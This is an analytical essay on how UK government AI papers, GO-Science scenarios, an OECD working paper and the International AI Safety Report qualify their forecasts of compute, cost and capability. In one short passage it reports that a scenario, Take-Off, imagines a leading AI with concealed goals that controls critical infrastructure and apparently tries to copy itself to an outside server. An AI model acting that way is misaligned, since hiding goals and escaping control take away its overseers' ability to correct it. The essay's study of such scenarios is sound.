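The drafters also changed the timing of a warning about data shortages. The main paper says developers will need new sources of high-quality data to keep up the pace "past 2030", and cites Villalobos and colleagues. Those researchers expected high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, to run out much sooner, probably before 2026, and only low-quality text to last until somewhere between 2030 and 2050. Their date for the shortage falls within the "several years" for which the government expected rapid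 progress to continue, while the main paper's falls after that period. The drafters may have had good reasons to discount the earlier date. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary of the same work, the researchers called their own assumptions "unrealistic" because those assumptions allowed for no major gains in data efficiency. They also thought that AI-generated data might make the supply almost unlimited. The main paper includes neither the earlier date nor these reasons for doubting it.

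### The $150 billion footnote

According to the same passage, developers would have to spend "hundreds of billions of pounds" on a single training run for the growth in compute to last beyond 2030. A footnote starts from the reported $50 million cost of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and triples it every year for seven years to reach $150 billion, or roughly £120 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

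This is the most transparent projection in the UK government's main paper. It states a starting point, a rate, a period and a condition, so anyone can check it. The arithmetic is slightly off, since tripling $50 million seven times gives $109 billion. The rate apparently comes from Cottier (2023), *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning*, which the paper cites elsewhere. Cottier estimated that the cost of a final training run grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) a year, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56. The central estimate, roughly a 3.1-fold increase each year, gives $135 billion after seven years, and rounding it to 0.5 gives $158 billion. The starting point is uncertain too. According to another footnote in the main paper, OpenAI's chief executive put GPT-4's cost above $100 million, and starting from $100 million would double each of these totals. Epoch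 AI, which published Cottier's study, cautions that true costs could be several times larger or smaller than his estimates.

Cottier's separate estimate for the largest systems since 2015 was much lower, at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 1.6. At that rate, the same $50 million grows to about $1.3 billion after seven years, less than a hundredth of the footnote's answer. A later Epoch AI estimate for large models, 2.4-fold growth a year, gives about $23 billion. The choice of which systems to count therefore changes the projection more than moving across the whole 90% interval around the drafters' rate. If spending on the largest runs was growing at the slower rate, the available money would take longer to run out, but the scale-up that the paper describes was also slower than its figures suggest.

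### "Likely to continue for several years"

The paper concluded from these trends, in a section heading, that "Rapid AI progress is likely to continue for several years". It argued that progress has several causes, including more spending, cheaper hardware and better algorithms, so a limit on any one of them would be unlikely to stop it.

That argument supports a weaker claim than the heading, which is about pace. The UK government's own figures make the difference easy to calculate. Spending triples every year, a 30% annual fall in prices means each pound buys about 1.4 times as much compute, and better algorithms double what a given amount of compute achieves. Together they raise effective compute by

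3 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 8.6 times a year (before rounding the 1.4)

which is a doubling about every four months. If spending merely stopped growing, the factor would fall to 2.9 and the doubling time would lengthen to about eight months. Progress would not stop, but it would go at roughly half the speed. The causes could also fail together, since investors who lost patience would probably cut budgets for chips and for research at the same time.

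The paper has a long glossary but does not define "likely", "rapid" or "several years". It later drops the hedge, stating that investment "will continue to grow rapidly", although a footnote in the same paragraph warns that shortages may delay the expansion of AI hardware. The paper then concludes that the trends behind recent growth "will continue for the next several years".

### What scaling produces

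The UK's 2023 discussion paper qualifies its claims about what scaling produces much more than its claims about how fast scaling was happening. It says that a language model's error at predicting the next word falls predictably as compute and data increase, which researchers call a scaling law. But it also says that how long this pattern will last is uncertain, and that next-word prediction matters only because it correlates with performance at useful tasks. Average scores across many benchmarks also improve fairly predictably, but performance on a particular real-world problem does not. The paper states outright that nobody can reliably predict which new abilities a larger model will have.

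The discussion paper cited both sides of a dispute over whether AI models gain new abilities suddenly as they get larger. Wei and colleagues (2022) had reported tasks on which models showed no improvement until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If its reliability on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting credit rises from about 1% (0.8²⁰) to 36% (0.95²⁰), so a gradual improvement looks like a sudden one. The discussion paper noted that the interpretation was disputed and concluded that developers could not foresee the abilities, which holds on either view. However, the accompanying chart shows only the jumps, so a reader who skims the figures sees one side of the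 dispute. None of the captions or text descriptions for the scaling charts mentions an uncertainty interval.

The paper's verbal hedges do not always appear where readers need them. In a passage on the limitations of AI, the paper says that progress had greatly exceeded expert predictions in many areas and fallen short in others. A few paragraphs later, when it introduces the trends, it says only that the pace of progress had surprised forecasters.

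One plausible reason for the difference is that the UK government wanted to argue for more research. The unpredictability of new abilities is part of that argument. An interval around a growth rate would not have strengthened it, and may have seemed unnecessary to someone drafting for a general audience.

### Annex B in percentages

Annex B draws on intelligence assessments as well as research and expert advice. The probability yardstick appears after the conclusions, so readers can convert many of the annex's judgements into numbers. The judgements below all cover the period to 2025.

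| Judgement | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will release larger, better language models | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Criminals will adopt generative AI as fast as the general population | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Generative AI will speed up some related technologies, such as quantum computing | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| The pace of technological development will slow | Unlikely | 25–35% |
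| Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |

The judgement on hacking is the most surprising when converted to a number. Read literally, "unlikely" means up to a one-in-three chance that AI would fully automate computer hacking within about 18 months, the period Annex B uses for its overview of the risks. A minister who accepted that figure would have had reason to treat it as urgent. The analysts may have meant one of the yardstick's two lower terms, since they had just described experiments in finding vulnerabilities and evading detection as "significantly less mature". Without the percentages, readers would have taken "unlikely" as reassurance and had no figure to question.

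The judgement on pace leaves a 65–75% chance of no slowdown, and it raises a question about the main paper's "several years". If the risk of a slowdown is 30% in every 18 months, the chance of avoiding one for t months is

P(no slowdown) = 0.7^(t/18)

which comes to 49% after three years and 30% after five. On that assumption, uninterrupted progress for several years was less likely than not. The two papers need not conflict. The risk might fall over time, and progress could slow somewhat and still count as rapid. But because the main paper defines none of its terms, readers can't tell whether its drafters were more confident than the analysts or were making a weaker claim.

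The yardstick covers only part of Annex B. The analysts wrote that generative AI "will increase sharply the speed and scale of some threats" and that by 2026 synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content, but the yardstick includes neither "will" nor "could". They judged the release of larger models almost certain but called it "unclear" how far those models would improve practical applications, which matters more to most readers. "Almost certainly" appears ten times, three of them in predictions that unanticipated threats or risks will emerge, which would be very hard to prove wrong.

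Annex B also lacks confidence ratings and footnotes. Its evidence on the growth of compute is a chart, and the chart's text description confuses total operations with operations per second. The description gives the increase as 0.1 peta-operations (10¹⁴) to "over 10 billion" (10¹⁰), which taken literally is a ten-thousandfold decrease.

### Using two languages in one package

The two papers could reasonably be written differently. The yardstick suits specific events with a near deadline, and the analysts said they stopped at 2025 because the subject was so hard to assess. The main paper covers longer-term and more disputed questions, where explaining the dispute may be more useful than giving a percentage. With some effort, readers can also use its 279 footnotes to trace its growth rates to the research and find the missing intervals. Annex B gives probabilities but doesn't let readers find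 out what any of them is based on.

According to Annex B, generative AI will "almost certainly" continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers "seeking to conduct previously unattainable attacks". In that annex, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95–100%. The main paper repeats the sentence, with a footnote to Annex B, but changes its subject to frontier AI and drops the words about unattainable attacks. It uses both "almost certainly" and, elsewhere in its discussion of cyberattacks, "highly likely" without giving a probability scale.

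Readers who recognise these terms might reasonably apply the yardstick to the rest of the main paper. "Likely to continue" would then mean a 55–75% chance, leaving up to a 45% chance that rapid progress would not continue. That is more doubt than the heading seems to convey, and it conflicts with "will continue" in the conclusion. Readers who see only the main paper will interpret "almost certainly" as loosely as any other phrase. Neither group can compare a "likely" in one paper with a "likely" in the other. The UK government could have avoided the confusion with one sentence in the main paper's introduction stating whether the yardstick applied to it.

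## What do government scenarios convey that a trend line does not?

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, looked ahead to 2030 in *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), Annex A of the UK's summit package. It accepted that larger models had improved steadily enough to give "some basis for making predictions". But it called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" and offered ministers five plausible scenarios.

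They objected that forecasts depend on assumptions, often draw on a narrow pool of experts, and often overestimate or underestimate technological progress. But scenarios usually depend on more assumptions, and past errors in both directions are a reason to give a forecast a wider range. Their stronger objection was that a forecast omits much of what ministers need to know, such as what people might achieve by combining several AI systems, how laws and organisations will respond, and whether the public will accept the technology. Extending the curve for training compute doesn't answer these questions.

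The analysts still judged how likely the trend was to continue. They considered it "almost certain" that leading models would improve over the next few years if developers kept their access to data, compute, money and skills. They also listed four developments that could make the current approach falter: a shortage of compute, weaker returns from scaling, a shortage of good training data, and slow adoption. Readers can watch for each of these, so the list is more useful than a general warning about uncertainty.

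### How 32 combinations became five scenarios

The full account of the scenarios, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), has January 2024 on its cover but was not published until April 2025. The team first chose five "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are hard to predict: how capable AI systems are, who owns and can use them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how far countries cooperate.

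For each of five uncertainties, the team defined two plausible extremes for 2030, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team then checked every outcome against every other and discarded combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still vary in 2³ ways. The removals overlap, but ruling out as few as four pairs can reduce 32 combinations to 13, so a few judgements can determine which futures ministers consider.

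Experts voted on the 13 and chose the five they found most diverse and informative. The team then wrote a narrative for each and scored it from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
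| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A trend line of AI capability would end at the same point in both of the scenarios in the last two rows, but a government would need different rules for each. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, anyone can obtain powerful open-source models, and the harm comes from accidents and misuse. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, few organisations control the best systems, and one of those systems may have become too general for anyone to test fully. A minister preparing for the first would need rules that cover everyone who modifies a model, while one preparing for the second could concentrate on a few companies.

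The team checked combinations of extremes for consistency, but 12 of the 25 final scores are intermediate (2, 3 or 4). The check therefore didn't directly cover most of the stories in their final form, and their coherence depends on the writers' judgement.

The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, so the number of scenarios that share a feature does not show how likely that feature is. For example, two of the five scenarios reach the top capability score, but this does not mean GO-Science gave advanced AI a 40% chance.

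GO-Science also deliberately left out largely benign futures. The team wanted policymakers to test their own ideas against the scenarios, so it assumed that the UK government would introduce no new policies. Most of the experts it consulted thought that managing the risks would require new policies. The team disclosed this choice in the executive summary and conceded that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. Readers who see only the scenario names and scores could easily mistake a set of difficult cases for the whole range of possibilities.

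Annex A outlined the five scenarios in October 2023, but the full report did not appear until April 2025. It described leading AI systems as they stood in October 2023, before developers began training models to reason step by step. GO-Science had warned that parts of the work might soon become dated.

### How the 2026 update moved the lowest and highest cases

GO-Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026, with help from the AI Security Institute and the UK's technology department. The team kept the earlier method but made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI. They also grouped five new scenarios by how fast capabilities advance. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, which score 1 for capability. It continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which score 3, and takes off in Take-Off, which scores 5. The team said that estimating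 likelihood was outside the report's scope.

GO-Science's average capability score fell from 3.6 in 2023 to 2.6 in 2026, even though the team described dramatic advances in between. The score fell because the scale is relative to the present. A score of 1 in 2026 means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". Comparing the two sets of scores directly would wrongly suggest that GO-Science had become more sceptical about AI, when even its lowest case assumed much more capable systems than it had in 2023.

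In the 2023 version of that case, AI Disappoints, systems had improved "somewhat" since the early 2020s and investors were looking for the next big thing. In the 2026 version, the slowed trajectory, AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, writes nearly all code, and completes tasks in those fields that would take an experienced person days. People are still better at open-ended work and producing new insights. The report excludes judgements of likelihood from its scope, but its annex on changes since 2023 states that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint".

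The highest scenario also changed. In the 2023 knife's edge scenario, one system "may have become" too general to evaluate, so the people in the story didn't know how dangerous it was. In its successor, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and automated research speeds up its own improvement. The leading system has concealed goals and controls critical infrastructure, and the safety score fell from 4 to 1. The team settled the question of whether the system is dangerous, partly because they merged the 2023 scenario with Unpredictable Advanced AI.

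The merger also left no scenario that combines the most capable AI with open access, as one did in 2023. In 2026 the only scenario that scores 5 for access scores 1 for capability, and in Take-Off the notable developers have stopped releasing open models. Yet the update's evidence section puts the gap between closed models and equally capable open ones at about three months. Because that gap is so short, very capable AI that anyone can download should have had a scenario. GO-Science said it merged the two old scenarios because they overlapped, but they were at opposite ends of the scale for access.

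The names of the trajectories suggest a link to measured trends that is hard to verify. In the trajectory where progress continues, AI in 2030 can complete tasks that would take a person "a month or longer". METR's long-run trend, extended from 12 hours in early 2026, reaches a month by early 2028. On that measure, the continued trajectory could describe a considerable slowdown. It could also be consistent with the trend if the team had in mind a success rate well above METR's 50%. Readers can't tell which, because the trajectories include no success rate. GO-Science cautioned that the higher scenarios are not simple extrapolations from any one benchmark. That is reasonable, but a scenario described as "continued" progress should still specify the trend it refers to.

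Readers shouldn't put much weight on single scores either. According to the annex on changes, Slow Burn's score for access rose from 1 to 2, but the scenario itself lists it as 3.

### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the measured trends in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They described four scenarios for AI capability and two variants of each, such as one in which progress continues but AI still can't handle physical work. They listed reasons to believe and to doubt each scenario, and calculated the length of task that AI might complete with a 50% success rate by mid-2030. The table gives their figures for software engineering and some of the evidence.

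| OECD scenario | Task length in 2030 | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | Some larger models improved less than their developers had hoped | Five years will probably bring at least some better algorithms |
| Progress slows | 2 days | Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models takes about 100 times the compute of the last | The compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 |
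| Progress continues | 24 days | Developers could probably keep scaling at current rates until about 2030 | Weaknesses in learning on the job and in creativity may resist new methods |
| Progress accelerates | More than a month | AI has already improved algorithms used in chip design and AI training | In one randomised trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20% |

The lists make the paper easier to challenge than a set of stories would be. For example, a reader who learns that AI tools now speed up experienced developers can tell which scenario has become more plausible.

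The task length in each scenario follows a simple rule. If progress stalls, the length doubles once more and stops. If progress continues, the length keeps doubling at the current rate, about every seven months for software. In one of the other two scenarios, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in the other it takes 10% less time. At a constant rate, the length would double 8.1 times in the 57 months between October 2025, when Hobbs and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, and July 2030, growing from two hours to about 560. The paper's figure of 24 days matches this only if a day means 24 hours. At METR's 167 working hours a month, 560 hours is more than three months of work, but in the scenario's description, AI does tasks that take people roughly a month.

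The accelerating rule has a stranger result. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time, all the doublings that will ever happen fit into

7 + 7(0.9) + 7(0.9)² + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

so the task length becomes infinite in August 2031. By July 2030 it has already doubled about 16 times, to some 130,000 hours, which is more than 60 years of work. The table entry "more than a month" is true but conceals how extreme the assumption is. At the other end, a small change to the rule would have changed the answer a great deal, and none of the four figures has a range around it. One set of figures also appears to contain a mistake. For questions in science, the paper gives a longer task length if progress slows (over a month) than if it continues (one month).

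The lowest figure was soon out of date. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the paper, was three times the task length at which progress was supposed to stall, and even the lower bound of METR's interval was above that length. Progress could still have stalled in 2026, but at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues stated when their evidence ended, so careful readers could allow for later results.

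The paper assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios and does not formally rank them, and it concludes that the evidence is too weak to dismiss any. However, the nine technical experts interviewed for it expected performance in 2030 that matched the two middle scenarios, though all nine thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Nine interviews are a small sample, but this is the closest thing in the paper to a central estimate, and it appears only in a late chapter. The executive summary reports that the experts had little confidence in their predictions and that their views supported keeping all four scenarios. It omits what they expected, so a minister who reads only the summary would underestimate how much the experts had to say.

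The OECD and UK scenarios also differ in the lowest outcome they treat as plausible. Hobbs and colleagues included a plateau at roughly the 2025 level, while four months later GO-Science excluded one at the 2026 level. New results in those months may explain part of the difference. The two teams may also have given a plateau the same chance, say 5%, which one considered plausible and the other considered too remote to include. Without stated probabilities, readers can't tell whether the teams disagreed about how likely a plateau was or about what "plausible" means.

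### The same dispute in climate science

Climate scientists argued a generation earlier over whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The following year it used them to project warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C by 2100. The two ends of that range call for very different policies. In *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001), a commentary in *Nature*, the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that if the experts did not supply probabilities, users with less knowledge would make up their own.

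He also warned that assuming equal odds for everything doesn't work. Equal odds on the causes make extreme results less likely than middling ones. For example, if emissions and the climate's sensitivity to them are each equally likely to be low, medium or high, both are high in only one of the nine combinations, while three give a middling total.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the emissions scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that probabilities in natural science come from repeated observations, which are impossible for the twenty-first century. Social and economic developments also depend on each other and on choices people have yet to make, so an analyst can't assign separate probabilities to population, economic growth and technology and multiply them. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that experts' probabilities would hide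 the uncertainty by making opinions look scientific.

Schneider's prediction fits what has happened with the UK scenarios. The 2026 update includes a case study from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios for its own planning. The department treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, giving no weight in its planning to the two scenarios in which progress slows. This was sensible because it wanted to see how the health system would cope with advanced AI. But if it used the results to set a budget, it would be relying on a judgement about AI progress that GO-Science had declined to make.

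Giving every scenario equal odds is no better a guess for AI than it was for the climate. A reader who did this with the UK scenarios would have put the chance of the highest capability at 40% in 2023 and 20% in 2026. The chance would have fallen only because two scenarios were merged.

Climate research also shows how people can come to treat one scenario as the default. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that many studies had presented the highest of a later set of emissions pathways as "business as usual", although its developers had meant it as a high-end case. The IPCC's 2021 report noted that the likelihood of such high emissions was considered low, but by then researchers had used that pathway for years to describe where the world was heading. Readers could treat the UK's continued trajectory scenario the same way, because its name makes it sound like the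 forecast.

The reply from Grübler and Nakicenovic applies better to some parts of the AI scenarios than to others. Nobody has a useful base rate for whether the US and China will agree on AI safety standards by 2030, and the answer depends partly on decisions by the governments that read such reports. The UK scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing, so any probability for them would have to be conditional on that assumption, which their authors considered implausible when they wrote the first set.

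AI capability is different because new results soon test any forecast of it. A few months of new data made the OECD's lowest task length obsolete. GO-Science wrote in defence of scenarios that deep uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities", which is too strong a claim about the speed of AI progress. A single government, particularly the UK's, also has limited influence over how fast AI capability advances.

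GO-Science had already judged how likely some outcomes were. It discarded 19 of 32 combinations partly because they were implausible, which means it judged them improbable. In the 2026 key findings, it expects a few large companies to continue to dominate the most advanced AI, which counts against Open Frontier, the scenario in which many companies and countries compete. These judgements are reasonable, but they are scattered through the text and expressed in undefined terms. A single table of rough odds would be easier for readers to question.

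### Vivid stories and overconfidence

In *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008), Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, concluded that scenarios built around detailed storylines can make users overconfident, although the scenarios' makers intend the opposite. A detailed storyline is easy to imagine, and people tend to judge events they can easily imagine as more likely. The detail also makes it harder to think of other ways the future could turn out.

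Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely, even though each detail can only lower its probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave a higher probability on average, even though its event could not happen without the first group's event.

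The UK's Slow Burn scenario has many such details. Progress slows after 2028, AI company shares fall in the same year, the US keeps only a narrow lead, defensive cyber tools keep up with attackers, populist parties campaign against AI, and job losses mostly affect junior staff. If each of these had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story would be

0.7⁶ ≈ 12%

while the chance that progress slows would be 70%. A reader who finds the full story convincing may become too confident in the details, and one who finds the story far-fetched may wrongly dismiss the slowdown along with it. Take-Off even includes a leaked memo suggesting that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server. GO-Science told readers that getting value from scenarios requires "suspending disbelief" to some extent, which is good advice for a planning exercise and bad preparation for judging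 odds.

Several features of the AI scenarios reduce this danger. Five contrasting stories are less likely than a single story to fix one future in a reader's mind. The UK team also published the three capability trajectories separately, without the plots about elections and share prices. The danger is smallest in the OECD paper, because its scenarios are mostly lists of what AI can and can't do, followed directly by objections. As a result, though, the paper conveys much less about how a health service or a labour market would cope.

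### Which decisions need probabilities

Missing probabilities matter more for some decisions than for others. GO-Science does not draw this conclusion, but its 2023 policy lessons support it. One of the two groups of lessons consists of "low regret" measures, such as reducing bias in AI systems, teaching people to use AI safely and working with other countries. These help in all five scenarios, so a minister can adopt them without knowing which scenario is most likely. Scenarios are well suited to identifying such measures, while a trend line would be of little use.

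The second group consists of trade-offs, such as whether to let companies release powerful models openly. Restrictions could prevent serious harm in the "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scenario, but in "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" they could strengthen the few companies that already hold too much power. To weigh these effects, a minister needs some idea of how likely each scenario is.

That view can be rough. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent £50 billion of damage if AI takes off, but would achieve nothing otherwise. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of take-off exceeds

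1 / 50 = 2%

The minister only needs to know that the chance is above 2%, not whether it is 10% or 30%. A lower bound from the experts would be enough, and would avoid most of the false precision that Grübler and Nakicenovic feared.

Both teams could have reported what experts expected for capability. Hobbs and colleagues could have put their nine experts' expectations in the executive summary. GO-Science consulted experts from across government, academia and industry, and could have asked each for rough odds on the three trajectories, then published the spread of answers with a warning about low confidence. It could still have left the five full scenarios without probabilities, for departments to test their plans against.

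## How has the International AI Safety Report qualified its projections of compute and benchmarks?

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit backed a shared scientific report on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a short update on capabilities, came out that October. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), was published in February 2026.

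Each version of the International AI Safety Report covers the same trends, so readers can compare how each one qualifies its claims about them. The table gives the main claims about training compute, benchmarks and the overall outlook.

| Claim | Edition | Condition | Range | Counter-view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026, the largest training runs will use 40 to 100 times the compute of 2023's largest | May 2024 | If recent trends continue | 40 to 100 | Data, chips, money or local power may run short |
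| The multiple will be roughly 100 by the end of 2026 and 10,000 by 2030 | January 2025 | If recent trends continue | None | Today's pace will probably become infeasible after the 2020s |
| Training methods will be 3 to 20 times more efficient by the end of 2026 | May 2024 | If recent trends continue | 3 to 20 | Returns may soon diminish |
| Training methods will be about 27 times more efficient by the end of 2026 | January 2025 | None stated with the figure | None | Estimates of the rate are highly uncertain |
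| The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from under 5% to about 26% | October 2025 | Not a projection | None | Success on realistic workplace tasks remains low |
| Capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly | May 2024 and January 2025 | None | Three speeds, no probabilities | Experts disagree about what scaling can achieve |
| Progress to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue, or accelerate | February 2026 | An example cause for the first and last | Three branches, no probabilities | Benchmarks often overstate practical usefulness |

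### How a range for 2026 became a single number

Bengio's interim report estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Three years of growth at that rate gives 4³ = 64, so the projected range of 40 to 100 times extends about a factor of 1.6 to either side of the trend. Eight months later, Bengio's January 2025 report used the same growth rate, starting year and condition but projected "roughly 100x", the top of the earlier range.

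The body of the January edition measures growth from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and fourfold annual growth from then until the end of 2026 gives about 190. The new figure, a round 100, is a sensible choice between 64 and 190, but readers can't tell from "roughly" that the starting date alone can change the answer threefold.

The projection for training efficiency changed in a similar way. The May 2024 edition estimated that better algorithms made training 1.5 to 3 times more efficient each year. The January 2025 edition gave a single rate of 3, marked "higher uncertainty". Both editions cite the same finding for language models, that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. A rate of 3 is a fair summary of that evidence, but the later edition left out the slower rates in the earlier range.

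Multiplying the two projections together gives the growth in effective compute by the end of 2026:

May 2024: 40 × 3 = 120 to 100 × 20 = 2,000

January 2025: 100 × 27 = 2,700

The later figure is above the top of the earlier range, although the highest growth rates the writers cited had not changed. The writers noted that this matters for regulation because some policies rely on monitoring training compute. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could match such a model and avoid the law with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations if methods become three times more efficient, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ if they become 27 times more efficient.

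The January edition gives a single figure for growth in compute by 2030, 10,000-fold. Its executive summary gives the date as "by 2030", while its body gives it as "by the end of the decade". If compute grows fourfold a year, it increases about 4,000-fold from the end of 2023 to the start of 2030, but about 50,000-fold from GPT-4's release to the end of 2030. The choice of start and end dates alone therefore changes the result about twelvefold.

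The growth rate is itself uncertain. Both editions state that training compute for notable models had doubled about every six months, or fourfold growth a year, but give no interval for this rate. Over seven years, doubling every six months gives about 16,000-fold growth, while doubling every seven months gives only about 4,000-fold. The 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues, one of the January edition's sources for past compute, had found slower growth among the largest systems. Newer data from Epoch AI may well justify fourfold growth for leading models, but the report could have stated how much the rate depends on which systems an analyst counts.

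Both editions of the International AI Safety Report include Epoch AI's error margins for individual models. According to a caption under the chart of past compute, the estimates should be accurate within a factor of two, or a factor of five for undisclosed models such as GPT-4. The report does not repeat this warning with its 2030 projection, although the projection uses GPT-4 as its baseline. The absolute size of a training run "10,000 times" larger is therefore uncertain by up to a factor of five in either direction, which is equivalent to about 14 months of progress at fourfold annual growth.

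### Whether the compute trend can last until 2030

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report went further than the interim report by assessing whether a 10,000-fold increase in training compute was physically possible. It relied mainly on a 2024 Epoch AI analysis by Sevilla and others, which estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. In a caption, the report warns of "many orders of magnitude of uncertainty" but concludes that the 10,000-fold increase appears technically feasible.

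| Constraint | What the January 2025 text gives for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Training data, including images and sound | Enough for runs 1,000 to 10 million times GPT-4's |
| Moving data between chips in time | Runs become impossible at 10,000 to 10 million times GPT-4's |
| Chip production | Enough for runs 100,000 times GPT-4's |
| Electricity | The largest runs need 1 to 5 gigawatts |

The ranges for data and for communication between chips are among the few Epoch AI intervals included in the report's text, and they are less reassuring than its conclusion. At the lowest estimate for data, developers following the projected path would run out in 2028, yet the report's heading for that passage describes data as "likely enough" until 2030. The lowest estimate for communication between chips equals the level that the trend would reach in 2030. Even the tenfold margin for chips would last only about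 20 months at fourfold annual growth.

The writers judged each constraint separately. Energy "likely" won't stop the trend before the end of the decade, chips are "unlikely" to, and data will "likely" suffice. If each of those judgements had an 80% chance of being right and the three were independent, the chance that all were right would be

0.8³ ≈ 51%

A company that can finance a power station can also outbid others for chips, so the constraints probably aren't independent and the true figure would be higher. But three separate "likely" statements don't imply that the whole trend is "likely".

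The energy figures are also hard to reconcile between editions. Bengio's interim report of May 2024 described a 960-megawatt data centre as enough for a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's. At the same efficiency, a run 10,000 times the size would need 96 gigawatts. The January edition's figure of 1 to 5 gigawatts would require each watt to support 19 to 96 times as much training. Hardware efficiency improving 1.3-fold a year, the rate in both editions, provides less than a factor of three in four years. Longer training runs and lower-precision arithmetic could provide more, but neither passage explains the difference. The larger uncertainty is in assumptions that readers can't see, although the range of 1 to 5 gigawatts looks like an error bar.

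The four constraints are all physical, so they exclude money. The May 2024 report estimated that large technology companies had enough cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger, and that growth beyond this would be harder to finance. The 10,000-fold increase projected for 2030 is roughly ten times the top of that range. The January outlook omits the cash estimate and says only that returns may not justify the expense. The estimate would have helped readers judge the projection more than another general caution.

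In its plainest warning, the January edition calls it "more likely" that today's pace will become infeasible after the 2020s. This could mean more likely than not, or more likely than before 2030. The first reading implies a probability above 50% that the trend will break, which is a much stronger hedge than "if recent trends continue".

### What the extra compute would achieve

Even a correct projection of compute would not show what models could do with it, and the first two editions qualified the step from compute to capabilities well. Both explained that scaling laws are patterns in past data and are not mathematically guaranteed to hold beyond the range already tested. The January edition added that the laws had held across million-fold to billion-fold increases in compute, and that nobody had scientifically established that they had broken down, despite news reports that they had. Like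 the UK's 2023 discussion paper, both editions also warned that particular abilities are harder to predict than average performance.

Capabilities can also improve without larger training runs. The January edition cites a review of 16 techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as further training on a specific task. These typically use less than 1% of the original training compute and improved results about as much as a fivefold increase in that compute would have. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a fivefold increase takes 14 months. Capabilities could therefore be more than a year ahead of a projection based on training compute alone.

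In the summary box of the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues credited recent improvements to reinforcement learning "as opposed to" building larger models. They were more careful in the body, where they attributed the gains "in significant part" to new techniques and to letting models compute for longer when they answer. They also noted there that developers had released the four largest models yet, by training compute, during 2025. A reader of the box alone could conclude that larger training runs no longer mattered.

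The update contained no new compute projection, so it neither confirmed nor withdrew the 10,000-fold figure. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues stated that more compute in initial training was still improving models, although improvements increasingly came from later techniques. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the edition still describes growth in computing power since 2012 as exponential.

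### Benchmark scores without error bars

The captions of the benchmark charts in the four documents' capability chapters mention no error bars. The January 2025 edition does show uncertainty in a chart comparing AI agents with human experts on research engineering tasks, where the shaded regions are 95% confidence intervals, according to the caption.

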